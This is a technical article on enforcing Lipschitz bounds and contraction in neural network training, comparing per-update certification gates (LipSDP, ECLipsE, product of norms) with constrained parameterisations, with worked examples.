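# Enforcing Lipschitz and contraction constraints in neural network training: checking every update versus constraining the architecture

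## The constraint and the two ways to enforce it

A neural network computes a function that depends on numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce a loss on example data. A low loss on the examples does not guarantee how the network behaves on other inputs, so some applications need a property that holds for every input and can be proved from the weights alone. One such property is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how far the output can move when the input moves. Another is contraction, which applies to networks with an internal state that evolves over time and ensures that the effect of the initial state fades.

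An engineer can enforce either property by checking every proposed weight update and rejecting any that isn't proven to preserve the property, or by computing the weights with a formula that always produces a network that has it.

### The two properties

A function $f$ is Lipschitz if some number $L$ satisfies

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

The smallest such $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, and any larger number is only a Lipschitz bound. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) distinguishes the two because computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network with ReLU activations (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero), so in practice people use bounds.

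The Lipschitz constant also depends on the norms. The function $x_1+x_2$ has constant $\sqrt2$ if we measure the input by its Euclidean length, 2 if we use its largest absolute coordinate, and 1 if we use the sum of its absolute coordinates. For a linear layer $Wx+b$, the Euclidean constant is the largest singular value of $W$, called its spectral norm. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) points out that the constant is just the largest absolute row sum of $W$ for the largest-coordinate norm, and the largest absolute column sum for the sum norm.

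The function $f(x)=a\tanh(bx)$, with two weights $a$ and $b$, is about the smallest network that shows all of this. Its slope is $ab\,(1-\tanh^2(bx))$, which is largest in magnitude at $x=0$, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly $|ab|$.

Contraction takes the same inequality and applies it to a state update $x_{t+1}=F(x_t,u_t)$, where $u_t$ is the input at time $t$. Suppose $F$ has Lipschitz constant $\rho<1$ in the state, whatever the input. Two copies of the system that start in different states and receive the same inputs then satisfy

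$$\|x_t-y_t\| \le \rho^t\,\|x_0-y_0\|.$$

Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, call $\rho$ the contraction factor. The update $x_{t+1}=a\tanh(bx_t)+u_t$ contracts with $\rho=|ab|$ whenever that product is below 1. With $a=2$, $b=1$ and no input, it does not contract. Trajectories starting at 0.1 and −0.1 converge to about 1.915 and −1.915, so the gap between them grows from 0.2 to about 3.83.

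In continuous time, with $\dot x=F(x,u)$, the factor $\rho^t$ becomes $e^{-ct}$, where $c>0$ is the contraction rate. Contraction now depends on the one-sided Lipschitz constant. In one dimension, this is the largest value of the slope $F'$, whereas the ordinary Lipschitz constant is the largest value of $|F'|$. For example, the system $\dot x=-5x$ has Lipschitz constant 5 and one-sided constant −5, and it contracts at rate 5. A system with a large Lipschitz constant can therefore still contract in continuous time, provided its slope is negative. In higher dimensions, the matrix log norm of the Jacobian, $\mu(A)=\lim_{h\to0^+}(\|I+hA\|-1)/h$, replaces the slope.

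Weighted norms come in because a system can forget its starting point and still spread out at first. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, use the linear update $x_{t+1}=Ax_t$ with

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}0.5&2\\0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The spectral norm of $A$ is 2.06, so two states one unit apart can be about two units apart after one step. Every later step halves the gap. If distance is measured as $\sqrt{x_1^2+100\,x_2^2}$ instead, every step, including the first, multiplies the gap by at most 0.54. This distance is a special case of the norm $\|x\|_P=\sqrt{x^\top Px}$, where $P$ is a positive definite matrix. $A$ contracts in this norm with factor $\rho$ exactly when $\rho^2P-A^\top PA$ is positive semidefinite. For a fixed $A$ and $\rho$, this condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which requires a matrix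 that depends linearly on the unknowns, here $P$, to be positive semidefinite.

Converting the bound back to unweighted distance multiplies it by a constant, the condition number of the weighting, as *Contracting dynamical systems in Banach spaces* (2021) proves in general. Here the constant is 10, so $\|x_t-y_t\|\le 10\cdot0.54^t\,\|x_0-y_0\|$. A contraction proof in a badly conditioned norm may guarantee very little over the first few steps.

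### Why people want them

The best-known use is in classification. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest. Let $M$ be the margin, the winning score minus the runner-up, and let $L$ bound the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector. A perturbation $\delta$ of the input moves the score vector by at most $L\|\delta\|$. The difference of two scores is the inner product of that vector with one that contains a single +1 and a single −1 and so has length $\sqrt2$, which means the margin can fall by at most $\sqrt2L\|\delta\|$. No perturbation shorter than

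$$r=\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can change the answer. This is the certified radius of Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the version for other norms, with $2^{1/q}$ in place of $\sqrt2$ and $1/p+1/q=1$. If the largest coordinate measures the perturbation, the factor is 2.

Suppose the top two scores are 3.0 and 1.6. With $L=1$ the radius is 0.99. If the best available bound is 40, the radius is 0.025, even if the true constant is smaller, because only a proven bound can be used. A ratio of 40 is realistic, since Tsuzuku and colleagues computed a bound for an ordinarily trained network that was about 40 times the steepest slope found by a search. Giving each pair of classes its own constant recovers some of the loss. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) bound every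 score separately and note that bounding the difference of two scores directly is tighter still.

Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both $M$ and $L$ by ten, so $r$ doesn't change. Designers therefore usually fix $L=1$ and let training enlarge the margin. The radius guarantees only that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball, even if the network is confidently wrong. The usual measure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a radius of at least a stated size.

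Contraction matters most when a model takes its own output as input. Manchester and colleagues observe that a learned model with feedback can be unstable even when the system that generated the data is stable. A standard recurrent network with sigmoid activations has a bounded state but can still behave chaotically. A proof of contraction rules this out even for input sequences that were not in the training data. Instability is also a concern when a network controls a machine, and *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (2021) trains recurrent controllers under a stability constraint.

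Implicit layers, also known as equilibrium or fixed-point layers, output a solution $z$ of an equation such as $z=\sigma(Wz+Ux+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function. If the right-hand side is a contraction in $z$, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one solution, and plain iteration converges to it. Without a condition like this, the equation may have no solution or several. Wasserstein generative adversarial networks also use a Lipschitz bound. In these, a second network, the critic, estimates the distance between real and generated data. That distance is defined as a maximum over 1-Lipschitz functions, so a critic with a steeper slope estimates a different quantity.

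### One training step under each rule

At step $k$ the network has weights $w_k$. The optimiser draws a batch of data, computes the gradient $g_k$ of the loss, and proposes $w'=w_k-\eta g_k$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Nothing in this calculation uses the constraint. The same is true of popular optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient first.

A rejection gate tests proposed weights $w'$ before they replace the old ones. It uses a certifier, a procedure that takes fixed weights and either proves the constraint or fails to prove it. If the certifier finds a proof for $w'$, then $w_{k+1}=w'$; otherwise $w_{k+1}=w_k$ and the gradient computation is wasted. With the two-weight network at $a=0.9$, $b=1$ and the limit $L=1$, the gate keeps a proposal of $(1.05,\,0.94)$, whose product is 0.987, and discards $(1.05,\,1)$. If the initial weights have a proof, every later set does too,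 so an engineer can stop training at any step and still have the guarantee.

Enforcement by construction changes what the optimiser adjusts. It works on free parameters $\theta$, and a fixed map $\mathcal M$ turns them into weights $w=\mathcal M(\theta)$ that satisfy the constraint for every $\theta$. The gradient flows back through $\mathcal M$ by the chain rule, and the step on $\theta$ needs no test. For the small network one can take free parameters $t$ and $u$ and set

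$$b=e^{t},\qquad a=e^{-t}\sin u.$$

The product $ab$ equals $\sin u$, so it always lies between −1 and 1. Keeping $b$ positive doesn't exclude any function, because $(a,b)$ and $(-a,-b)$ give the same $f$. For a full layer, a simple map is $W=V/\|V\|$ with a free non-zero matrix $V$, which sets the spectral norm of $W$ to exactly 1.

A gate needs a new proof at every step, whereas a construction needs only one theorem about $\mathcal M$, which its designer proves before training begins. But the construction adds computation since, as Brau and colleagues note, the network has to evaluate $\mathcal M$ on every forward pass and differentiate through it on every backward pass.

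Both rules differ from a penalty, which adds a term for constraint violation to the loss and lets the optimiser trade violation against the original loss. For example, with $b=1$ and the loss $(a-2)^2$, which is lowest at $a=2$, adding the penalty $\mu\max(0,|a|-1)^2$ moves the minimum to $a=(2+\mu)/(1+\mu)$. This exceeds 1 for every finite $\mu$; at $\mu=100$ the Lipschitz constant is 1.0099. A penalty with a kink, $\mu\max(0,|a|-1)$, moves the minimum to exactly 1 once $\mu\ge2$, but training usually stops near a minimum rather than exactly on it.

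*Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) uses this compromise in practice. It multiplies the penalty weight by ten whenever the violation exceeds 0.001, so a smaller violation can remain when training ends. *LMI-Net* (2026) considers networks whose outputs must satisfy an LMI, and concludes that a penalty cannot guarantee this, especially on inputs unlike the training data.

Certifying once, after training, gives a guarantee, but the engineer can't choose its size beforehand. Leino and colleagues guide training with a fast running estimate of the Lipschitz constant, which may be too low, and then carefully compute the bound that the certificates use. If that bound is too large, the engineer has to train again. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), a survey of learned stability proofs for controllers, argues that checking after training does little to guide it. The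 survey also describes a method in which a verifier periodically checks the network and returns counterexamples as new training data. This resembles a gate, except that the violating weights stay in place while training continues.

"Prove-then-reject" is a descriptive label for the gate, not the name of a standard algorithm. Other authors use the term "feasibility check." The closest published methods shorten a bad step instead of rejecting it. *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) uses a backtracking line search, which cuts the step until the LMIs hold strictly. *Anytime-Feasible Gradient Descent for Constrained Optimization Under Gradient Uncertainty* (2026) accepts a step size only if the objective falls by enough and every constraint keeps some slack.

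In *GradRepair-ODE* (2026), "acceptance test" means a proof that an update will reduce the loss despite numerical error in the gradient. The test does not involve a Lipschitz bound.

Constraining the architecture is commonly called direct parameterisation, though the term's meaning has shifted. Wang and Manchester apply it to any differentiable map defined on all of $\mathbb R^N$ whose outputs satisfy the constraint. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) also requires the map to reach every member of the constraint set. A map that meets only the weaker definition may leave out most of the networks that satisfy the constraint.

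### Three nested sets

A certifier's certified set is the set of weight settings it passes. A sound certifier passes only settings that satisfy the constraint, and a complete certifier passes all of them, so a certifier that is both passes exactly the settings that satisfy the constraint. If such a certifier worked for any $L$, bisection on $L$ would give the exact Lipschitz constant. Computing that constant is NP-hard for general ReLU networks, so no such certifier can be fast unless P = NP. Practical certifiers are sound but incomplete.

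The gate can therefore reject a proposal for two reasons. Either the proposal violates the constraint, or it satisfies the constraint but the certifier cannot prove it, which is a false rejection. On the two-weight network, checking that $|ab|\le1$ is both sound and complete. A cruder certifier might check each layer separately, requiring $|a|\le1$ and $|b|\le1$. This is also sound, but its certified set is only a square, and it rejects $(4,\,0.25)$, whose Lipschitz constant is exactly 1.

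Constructions have the same gap, though it is less visible. The weights that $\mathcal M$ can produce are also only a subset of the permitted ones. Wang and Manchester prove that their map reaches exactly the weights that satisfy a particular LMI. A gate that used this LMI as its certifier would admit exactly the same networks, so any difference in the result would have to come from how the optimiser moves among them.

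How training can move depends on the shape of the permitted region. For $L=1$ the region $|ab|\le1$ lies between the hyperbolas $ab=1$ and $ab=-1$, with four arms that run out along the axes. It is not convex, since the points $(4,\,0.25)$ and $(0.25,\,4)$ both belong to it but their midpoint $(2.125,\,2.125)$ has a product of about 4.5. The set of contracting matrices is not convex either. Manchester and colleagues average the matrix $A$ above with its mirror image. Both have spectral radius 0.5, but their average has spectral radius 1.25 and is unstable. The matrices that contract under a single fixed $P$ do form a convex set, but different matrices need different $P$, so the full set is not convex.

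At a fraction $s$ of the way along the straight line from $(4,\,0.25)$ to $(0.25,\,4)$, the product $ab$ is $1+14.06\,s(1-s)$, so the gate discards every step in that direction that stops short of the far end. The gate allows a detour that lowers $a$ first and then raises $b$. No detour is necessary in the coordinates $t$ and $u$. Both networks have $u=\pi/2$, one at $t=-1.39$ and the other at $t=1.39$, and every point on the straight line between them has $ab=1$.

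## What a certifier can prove, and at what price

A gate with limit $L$ must decide whether the proposed network's Lipschitz constant is at most $L$. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that this problem is NP-hard. An engineer must therefore either compute an exact answer, which may take exponentially long, or use a faster certifier that sometimes rejects networks that satisfy the limit.

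### Exact methods

A ReLU neuron has slope 1 when its input is positive and 0 when it is negative. For one hidden layer, $f(x)=W_1\phi(W_0x+b_0)+b_1$, the slope at an input is the matrix $W_1DW_0$, where $D$ is diagonal with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of this matrix over all the on-off patterns that occur in some region of inputs. Twenty neurons have about a million possible patterns, and 100 have about $10^{30}$. Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard by choosing weights for which finding the worst pattern means maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, which is itself NP-hard.

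Branch-and-bound methods are designed to avoid checking every pattern. They first compute an upper bound on the slope that holds for all patterns. If this bound exceeds $L$, they pick a neuron, split the patterns into those with the neuron on and those with it off, and bound each half. A half whose bound is at most $L$ needs no further splitting. The search ends when nothing is left to split, which proves the constraint, or when it finds an input where the slope exceeds $L$, which disproves it.

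With unlimited time, this certifier is sound and complete, so a gate that used it would never make a false rejection. But *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) classes branch and bound as exponential-time, along with exact methods based on mixed-integer programming. A gate would therefore need a time limit, and it would have to reject any proposal still undecided when time ran out. Bounds that hold only near one input are much easier to compute, but they don't prove a constraint that covers every input.

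### The product of layer norms

The cheapest certifier multiplies the spectral norms of the layers. A linear layer stretches distances by at most its spectral norm, and an activation with slope at most 1 doesn't stretch them any further. A network with $l$ hidden layers and weight matrices $W_0,\dots,W_l$ therefore satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\|W_l\|\,\|W_{l-1}\|\cdots\|W_0\|.$$

Power iteration estimates each norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by $W$ and then by $W^\top$. One round takes about as much computation as a forward and backward pass of a single example through the layer. Scaman and Virmaux implement the multiplication with automatic differentiation, so it also works for convolutions, whose full matrices can be too large to write out. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so it needs an added error margin to prove an upper bound.

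The product bound is exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most comes out aligned with the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux show that if these directions are random and every layer stretches one direction far more than the rest, each activation layer cuts the maximum possible stretch to about $1/\pi$ of its value in the product bound. With five linear layers, which have four activation layers between them, the product bound is then nearly 100 times too high.

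They also measured the gap on small trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, where a grid search finds the steepest slope fairly reliably. With 4 layers, the product bound was 33.0 and the steepest slope was 6.56. With 10 layers, they were 19,248 and 17.1.

Kuang and colleagues cite reports of bounds that are loose by factors ranging from about 100 to more than $10^{20}$. The upper figure comes from an experiment on a 100-layer network with random weights in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019). The experiment shows how errors multiply with depth, but it is a poor guide to trained networks of ordinary size.

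Two neurons are enough to make the product bound loose. The function $|x|=\mathrm{relu}(x)+\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ has Lipschitz constant 1. Its weights are

$$W_0=\begin{bmatrix}1\\-1\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_1=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Both layers have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. The first layer sends every change in $x$ along the direction $(1,-1)$, while the second layer stretches $(1,1)$ the most. These directions are perpendicular, but the product bound is calculated as if they were the same.

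The product also depends on how the weights represent the function. Since $\mathrm{relu}(10x)/10=\mathrm{relu}(x)$, the network with $W_0=(10,-1)^\top$ and $W_1=(0.1,\,1)$ also computes $|x|$, but its product bound is 10.1. Kuang and colleagues prove that such rescaling can make the product bound of any ReLU network arbitrarily large.

### LipSDP and its multipliers

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, uses more information about the activations. Compare two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$. Let $\Delta v_i$ be the difference in what enters neuron $i$ and $\Delta z_i$ the difference in what leaves it. If the activation's slope always lies between 0 and 1, as it does for ReLU and tanh, then $\Delta z_i$ cannot have the opposite sign to $\Delta v_i$ and cannot be larger in size. Both facts fit in one inequality:

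$$\Delta z_i\,(\Delta v_i-\Delta z_i)\ge0.$$

The product bound uses only the size and ignores the sign.

To combine the neurons, LipSDP gives each one a multiplier $\lambda_i\ge0$. For one hidden layer, $L$ is a valid bound if some choice of multipliers satisfies

$$L^2\|\Delta x\|^2-\|W_1\Delta z\|^2-2\sum_i\lambda_i\,\Delta z_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta z_i)\ \ge\ 0$$

for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$, with $\Delta v=W_0\Delta x$. The sum is never negative for a real pair of inputs, so $\|W_1\Delta z\|$, the change in the output, is at most $L\|\Delta x\|$. The left-hand side is quadratic in $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$. Writing $\Lambda$ for the diagonal matrix of multipliers, the condition becomes

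$$\begin{bmatrix}L^2I&-W_0^\top\Lambda\\-\Lambda W_0&2\Lambda-W_1^\top W_1\end{bmatrix}\succeq0,$$

where $\succeq0$ means positive semidefinite. For fixed weights this is an LMI in $L^2$ and $\Lambda$. Minimising $L^2$ subject to it is a semidefinite program (SDP), a kind of convex problem for which standard solvers exist.

The two-neuron network for $|x|$ needs no solver. With both multipliers equal to 1 and $L=1$, the quadratic expression is

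$$\Delta x^2-(\Delta z_1+\Delta z_2)^2-2\Delta z_1(\Delta x-\Delta z_1)-2\Delta z_2(-\Delta x-\Delta z_2)=(\Delta x-\Delta z_1+\Delta z_2)^2.$$

A square is never negative, so LipSDP proves a bound of 1, the true constant. For the rescaled network, the multipliers 0.01 and 1 give the same result.

LipSDP-Neuron uses a separate multiplier for every neuron, while LipSDP-Layer reduces computation by using one for a whole layer. LipSDP-Layer still gives a bound of 1 for the plain network, but 5.05 for the rescaled one.

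With more hidden layers, each layer gets its own diagonal matrix $\Lambda_i$. Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022), in *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, arrange the condition in blocks, one row of blocks per layer. For two hidden layers it is

$$\begin{bmatrix}
L^2I&-W_0^\top\Lambda_1&0&0\\
-\Lambda_1W_0&2\Lambda_1&-W_1^\top\Lambda_2&0\\
0&-\Lambda_2W_1&2\Lambda_2&-W_2^\top\\
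0&0&-W_2&I
\end{bmatrix}\succeq0,$$

and each further layer extends the same diagonal band.

Only neighbouring layers share a non-zero block, and the faster methods below depend on this.

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a third version, LipSDP-Network, which adds constraints on pairs of neurons and was meant to be the most accurate. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) shows that it is wrong by giving a counterexample in which two tanh neurons approximate a cosine. The steepest slope is close to 1, yet the LMI with pair constraints holds for arbitrarily small $L$.

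The mistake was to assume that if one neuron's input changes more than another's, its output does too. Suppose one ReLU's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's from 0 to 1. The first input changes more, but the first output stays at 0 while the second rises by 1. The other two versions are sound, but a gate built on LipSDP-Network would have accepted networks that break the limit.

LipSDP is much slower than the product bound. On a 9-core processor, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, 28 seconds for 1,000, and about 12 minutes for 3,000. LipSDP-Layer took roughly two thirds as long at the larger sizes. Checking 10,000 proposed updates at 28 seconds each would take more than three days.

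Fazlyab and colleagues also bounded the Lipschitz constant of a 500-layer network with 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes. They split the network into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of multiplying bounds layer by layer.

Even LipSDP-Neuron can give a very loose bound, because the biases cancel when the two inputs are compared and so never enter the LMI. Kuang and colleagues construct an example from neurons that all receive the same $x$ and whose outputs are added with alternating signs. With 100 neurons and equal biases, the outputs cancel and the function is constant, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. If the biases instead alternate between 1 and −1, the constant is 50. The weight matrices are the same in both cases, so LipSDP has to return at least 50 for both, and it returns exactly 50. The product bound is 100.

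A gate that uses either certifier with a limit of 1 would reject the constant function. It would never reject an update that changes only biases, because biases do not affect the certificate.

### Faster versions of the same certificate

Much of LipSDP's computation goes into searching for the multipliers. If they are already known, checking the LMI (with strict inequality) takes only a Cholesky factorisation, which writes a matrix as a triangular matrix times its transpose and succeeds exactly when the matrix is positive definite. Pauli, Funcke and colleagues use the matrix's zero blocks to split this into one small factorisation per layer.

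A gate could therefore try the multipliers from the last accepted network on the next proposal. This is sound, but it adds false rejections. With the multipliers (1, 1), a certifier can prove a bound of 1 for the plain version of $|x|$, but only 7.1 for the rescaled version.

Xu and Sivaranjani's *ECLipsE* (2024) finds new multipliers layer by layer. In the common case of slopes between 0 and 1, it starts from $M_0=I$ and computes

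$$M_i=\Lambda_i-\tfrac14\Lambda_iW_{i-1}M_{i-1}^{-1}W_{i-1}^\top\Lambda_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,l.$$

Here $\Lambda_i$ is the earlier multiplier matrix times $2/L^2$. If every $M_i$ is positive definite, the final bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $W_lM_l^{-1}W_l^\top$. Each $M_i$ defines a weighted distance on the outputs of layer $i$, and Kuang and colleagues explain that these distances can only shrink from one layer to the next. The bound then follows from a chain of inequalities, without multiplying layer norms.

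For $|x|$ with both multipliers equal to $\lambda$, the recursion gives $\sqrt{2/\lambda}$ for any $\lambda$ below 2, which approaches 1 as $\lambda$ approaches 2.

*ECLipsE* sets each $\Lambda_i$ using only the next weight matrix, whereas LipSDP sets them all together. The *ECLipsE* bound is always valid but may be looser. Its successor, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), has three variants. The most accurate solves a small SDP at each layer, a faster one uses fewer unknowns, and the third replaces the SDPs with a closed-form formula. This formula requires adjusting the assumed range of slopes, which can loosen the bound further.

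*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) rewrites LipSDP's LMI to exploit its zero blocks and proves that the estimate stays identical. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes LipSDP-based methods as much less scalable than the product of norms.

A certifier can get some of the accuracy without an SDP. Kuang and colleagues trained a classifier for MNIST handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, then searched for the neuron rescaling that minimized its product bound. This rescaling reverses the kind of increase that the factor of 10 caused in the bound for $|x|$.

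| Certifier | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 26.78 | not reported |
| Product after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 s |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s |

Rescaling alone achieved more than half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time. The timings come from one network and a general-purpose solver set to a very tight tolerance, so they probably overstate the time ECLipsE needs.

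The product bound can also become tighter during training if the loss includes a penalty on it. Many weight settings represent nearly the same function, and the penalty moves the optimiser towards those with a smaller product. Kuang and colleagues prove this for a simple case, a deep linear network that represents the identity, where minimising the product makes the bound exact. A gate doesn't have this effect, because the gradient still comes from the original loss alone.

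### Certifying contraction

Consider a recurrent network $x^+=\phi(Wx+Bu+b)$, where $x^+$ is the next state and $\phi$ again has slopes between 0 and 1. Two copies with the same input differ by $\Delta$ before the update and by $DW\Delta$ after it, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1. The plain test is $\|W\|\le\rho<1$. A better one measures distance in the weighted norm $\|x\|_P$, with a positive diagonal matrix $P$. Multiplying by $D$ cannot increase this distance, so

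$$\|DW\Delta\|_P^2\le\|W\Delta\|_P^2=\Delta^\top W^\top PW\Delta,$$

and the network contracts with factor $\rho<1$ if

$$W^\top PW\preceq\rho^2P.$$

A matrix $W$ is Schur diagonally stable if it passes this test for some positive diagonal $P$ and some $\rho<1$. For fixed $\rho$, the test is a linear matrix inequality (LMI) with one unknown per neuron.

The step involving $D$ can fail if $P$ is not diagonal. With $P=\begin{bmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{bmatrix}$, the vector $(1,1)$ has squared length 0.2, but setting its second coordinate to zero increases the squared length to 1.

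The weighting matters for a matrix such as

$$W=\begin{bmatrix}0.5&2\\0&0.5\end{bmatrix}.$$

Its spectral norm is 2.12, so the plain test fails. The weighting from the earlier linear example, $P=\mathrm{diag}(1,100)$, turns the 2 in the corner into 0.2 and lowers the norm to 0.61, so the network contracts with factor 0.61.

As in that example, the ordinary distance can still grow at first. Let $\phi$ be ReLU, with no input or bias, and start one copy at $(0,0)$ and the other at $(0,1)$.

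| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance | 1 | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.51 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Weighted distance | 10 | 5.39 | 3.20 | 1.95 | 1.18 | 0.70 |

The weighted distance falls by at least 39% at every step, but the ordinary distance first doubles and takes four steps to return to about its initial value. The certificate guarantees only that the ordinary distance after $t$ steps is at most $10\cdot0.61^t$ times the initial one, a factor that drops below 1 at the fifth step.

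A heavier weight on the second state gives a faster rate but a larger constant. With weight 100 the guarantee is $100\cdot0.51^t$, which drops below 1 only at the seventh step. An application with a hard limit on short-term deviations needs a bound on the constant as well as on $\rho$.

The diagonal test makes false rejections of its own. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, show that it is equivalent to the LMI certificate for activations with slopes anywhere between −1 and 1. ReLU and tanh never have negative slopes, and a test that uses this fact accepts more networks. It applies the LipSDP inequality with a diagonal multiplier matrix $Q$, which leaves $P$ free to be any positive definite matrix:

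$$\begin{bmatrix}\rho^2P&-W^\top Q\\-QW&2Q-P\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

For example, the matrix

$$W=\begin{bmatrix}0.6&0.6\\-0.6&-0.6\end{bmatrix}$$

fails the diagonal test for every choice of weights, and the best factor the test can reach is 1.2. The wider test passes it with $\rho=0.64$, using $Q=I$ and $P=\begin{bmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{bmatrix}$. The price is a larger search, since for $n$ neurons $P$ now has $n(n+1)/2$ unknown entries and $Q$ has another $n$.

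Continuous-time models can contract with an even wider range of weights. A single neuron with $W=-5$ fails both discrete tests, but $\dot x=-x+\phi(-5x+u)$ contracts at rate 1 because the slope of its right-hand side in $x$ never exceeds −1.

### How the certifier changes the gate

Suppose a gate checks proposed weights for the digit classifier above against a Lipschitz limit of 20. If the gate multiplies layer norms, it computes a bound of 26.78 and rejects the weights. Optimal rescaling lowers the bound to 21.94, which is still too high. ECLipsE gives a bound of 17.88, so the gate accepts. Since ECLipsE is sound, the true Lipschitz constant is at most 17.88, and the first two rejections are false.

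For a fixed network, loss and limit, the choice of certifier determines which good updates the gate rejects. On deep networks, the product bound can exceed the true Lipschitz constant by a factor of a thousand or more. A tighter certifier accepts some of the updates that would otherwise be rejected, but its computation must be repeated for every proposed update.

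## Running a rejection gate inside the training loop

A training loop that includes a certifier also needs starting weights that pass certification, a way to undo a step, and a rule for what to do after a rejection.

### The procedure

1. Choose starting weights $w_0$ that the certifier passes.
2. Save a snapshot of the weights and of the optimiser's memory, such as its momentum.
3. Draw a batch, compute the gradient and let the optimiser propose $w'=w_k+d_k$.
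4. Run the certifier on $w'$, with a time limit.
5. If the certifier finds a proof, keep $w'$ and save a new snapshot. If it fails or runs out of time, copy the old snapshot back.
6. After a rejection, either shorten $d_k$ and return to step 4, or draw a new batch and return to step 3. Stop training after a set number of rejections in a row.

Small initial weights usually satisfy the constraint. Pauli, Funcke and colleagues note that any limit $L>0$ can be met by making the weights small enough. With the product bound, the required scaling is easy to calculate. The digit classifier from the previous section has three weight matrices and a product bound of 26.78, so multiplying each matrix by 0.907 brings the bound just under 20. Scaling also changes what the network computes, so it makes sense to do it before training. For recurrent networks constrained by an LMI, Frank, Aspandi and colleagues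 solve one semidefinite program to get the initial weights in *Robust Recurrent Neural Network to Identify Ship Motion in Open Water* (2022).

The initial weights have to pass the certifier, which can reject weights that satisfy the constraint. For example, the two-weight network $a\tanh(bx)$ with $a=1.25$ and $b=0.76$ has Lipschitz constant 0.95, which is within a bound of 1. A gate that checks each layer separately would reject these weights because $a>1$, but one that checks $|ab|\le1$ would accept them.

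Suppose it does start there, and the optimiser proposes the step $(0.15,\,0.04)$. The gate halves the step after each rejection:

| Fraction of the step | $a$ | $b$ | $ab$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 1.12 | refuse |
| 1/2 | 1.325 | 0.78 | 1.034 | refuse |
| 1/4 | 1.2875 | 0.77 | 0.991 | keep |

This took three checks but only one gradient computation. The largest fraction that would pass is about 0.30, so the quarter step covers most of the available distance. Shortening the step will always work eventually if the current weights have $|ab|$ strictly below 1. If $|ab|$ is exactly 1, any step that raises it fails, however short, so the direction has to change.

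### Optimiser memory after a rejection

With momentum, the optimiser keeps a running sum of gradients $g$, such as $m\leftarrow0.9\,m+g$, and moves the weights in proportion to $-m$. Suppose the gate restores the weights after a rejection but not $m$. The next gradient is then about the same, so $m$ grows from $g$ towards $10g$ over repeated rejections. Each proposed update is longer than the last and generally less likely to pass.

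*Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, 2026) restores the weights and the optimiser state together. If the data loader also goes back to the same batch, the optimiser computes the same rejected update again, so the loop has to change either the batch or the step length.

When a shortened step passes, an engineer can keep either the old optimizer state or the new one. Keeping the new one seems reasonable, since the gradient was actually computed at $w_k$. The choice affects training progress but not the guarantee, because the certifier checks only the weights.

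Some stored numbers that look like memory do affect the guarantee. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales its inputs, keeps running averages during training, and the deployed network divides by a running standard deviation. The averages change on every forward pass during training, even without an optimiser step, so the snapshot has to include them and the certifier has to treat them as weights.

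### Why every checkpoint satisfies the constraint

Let $C$ be the certified set. The starting weights $w_0$ are in $C$ because step 1 requires it. If $w_k$ is in $C$, then $w_{k+1}$ is either a proposal that passed the certifier or an exact copy of $w_k$, so it is also in $C$. By induction, every $w_k$ is in $C$. Since the certifier is sound, every saved checkpoint satisfies the constraint.

The argument rests on three assumptions:

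- The certifier is sound. With an unsound one such as LipSDP-Network, every checkpoint would still be in $C$, but not necessarily within the limit.
- The start passes. If it doesn't, the gate keeps restoring unproven weights until some proposal passes, and the guarantee begins only then.
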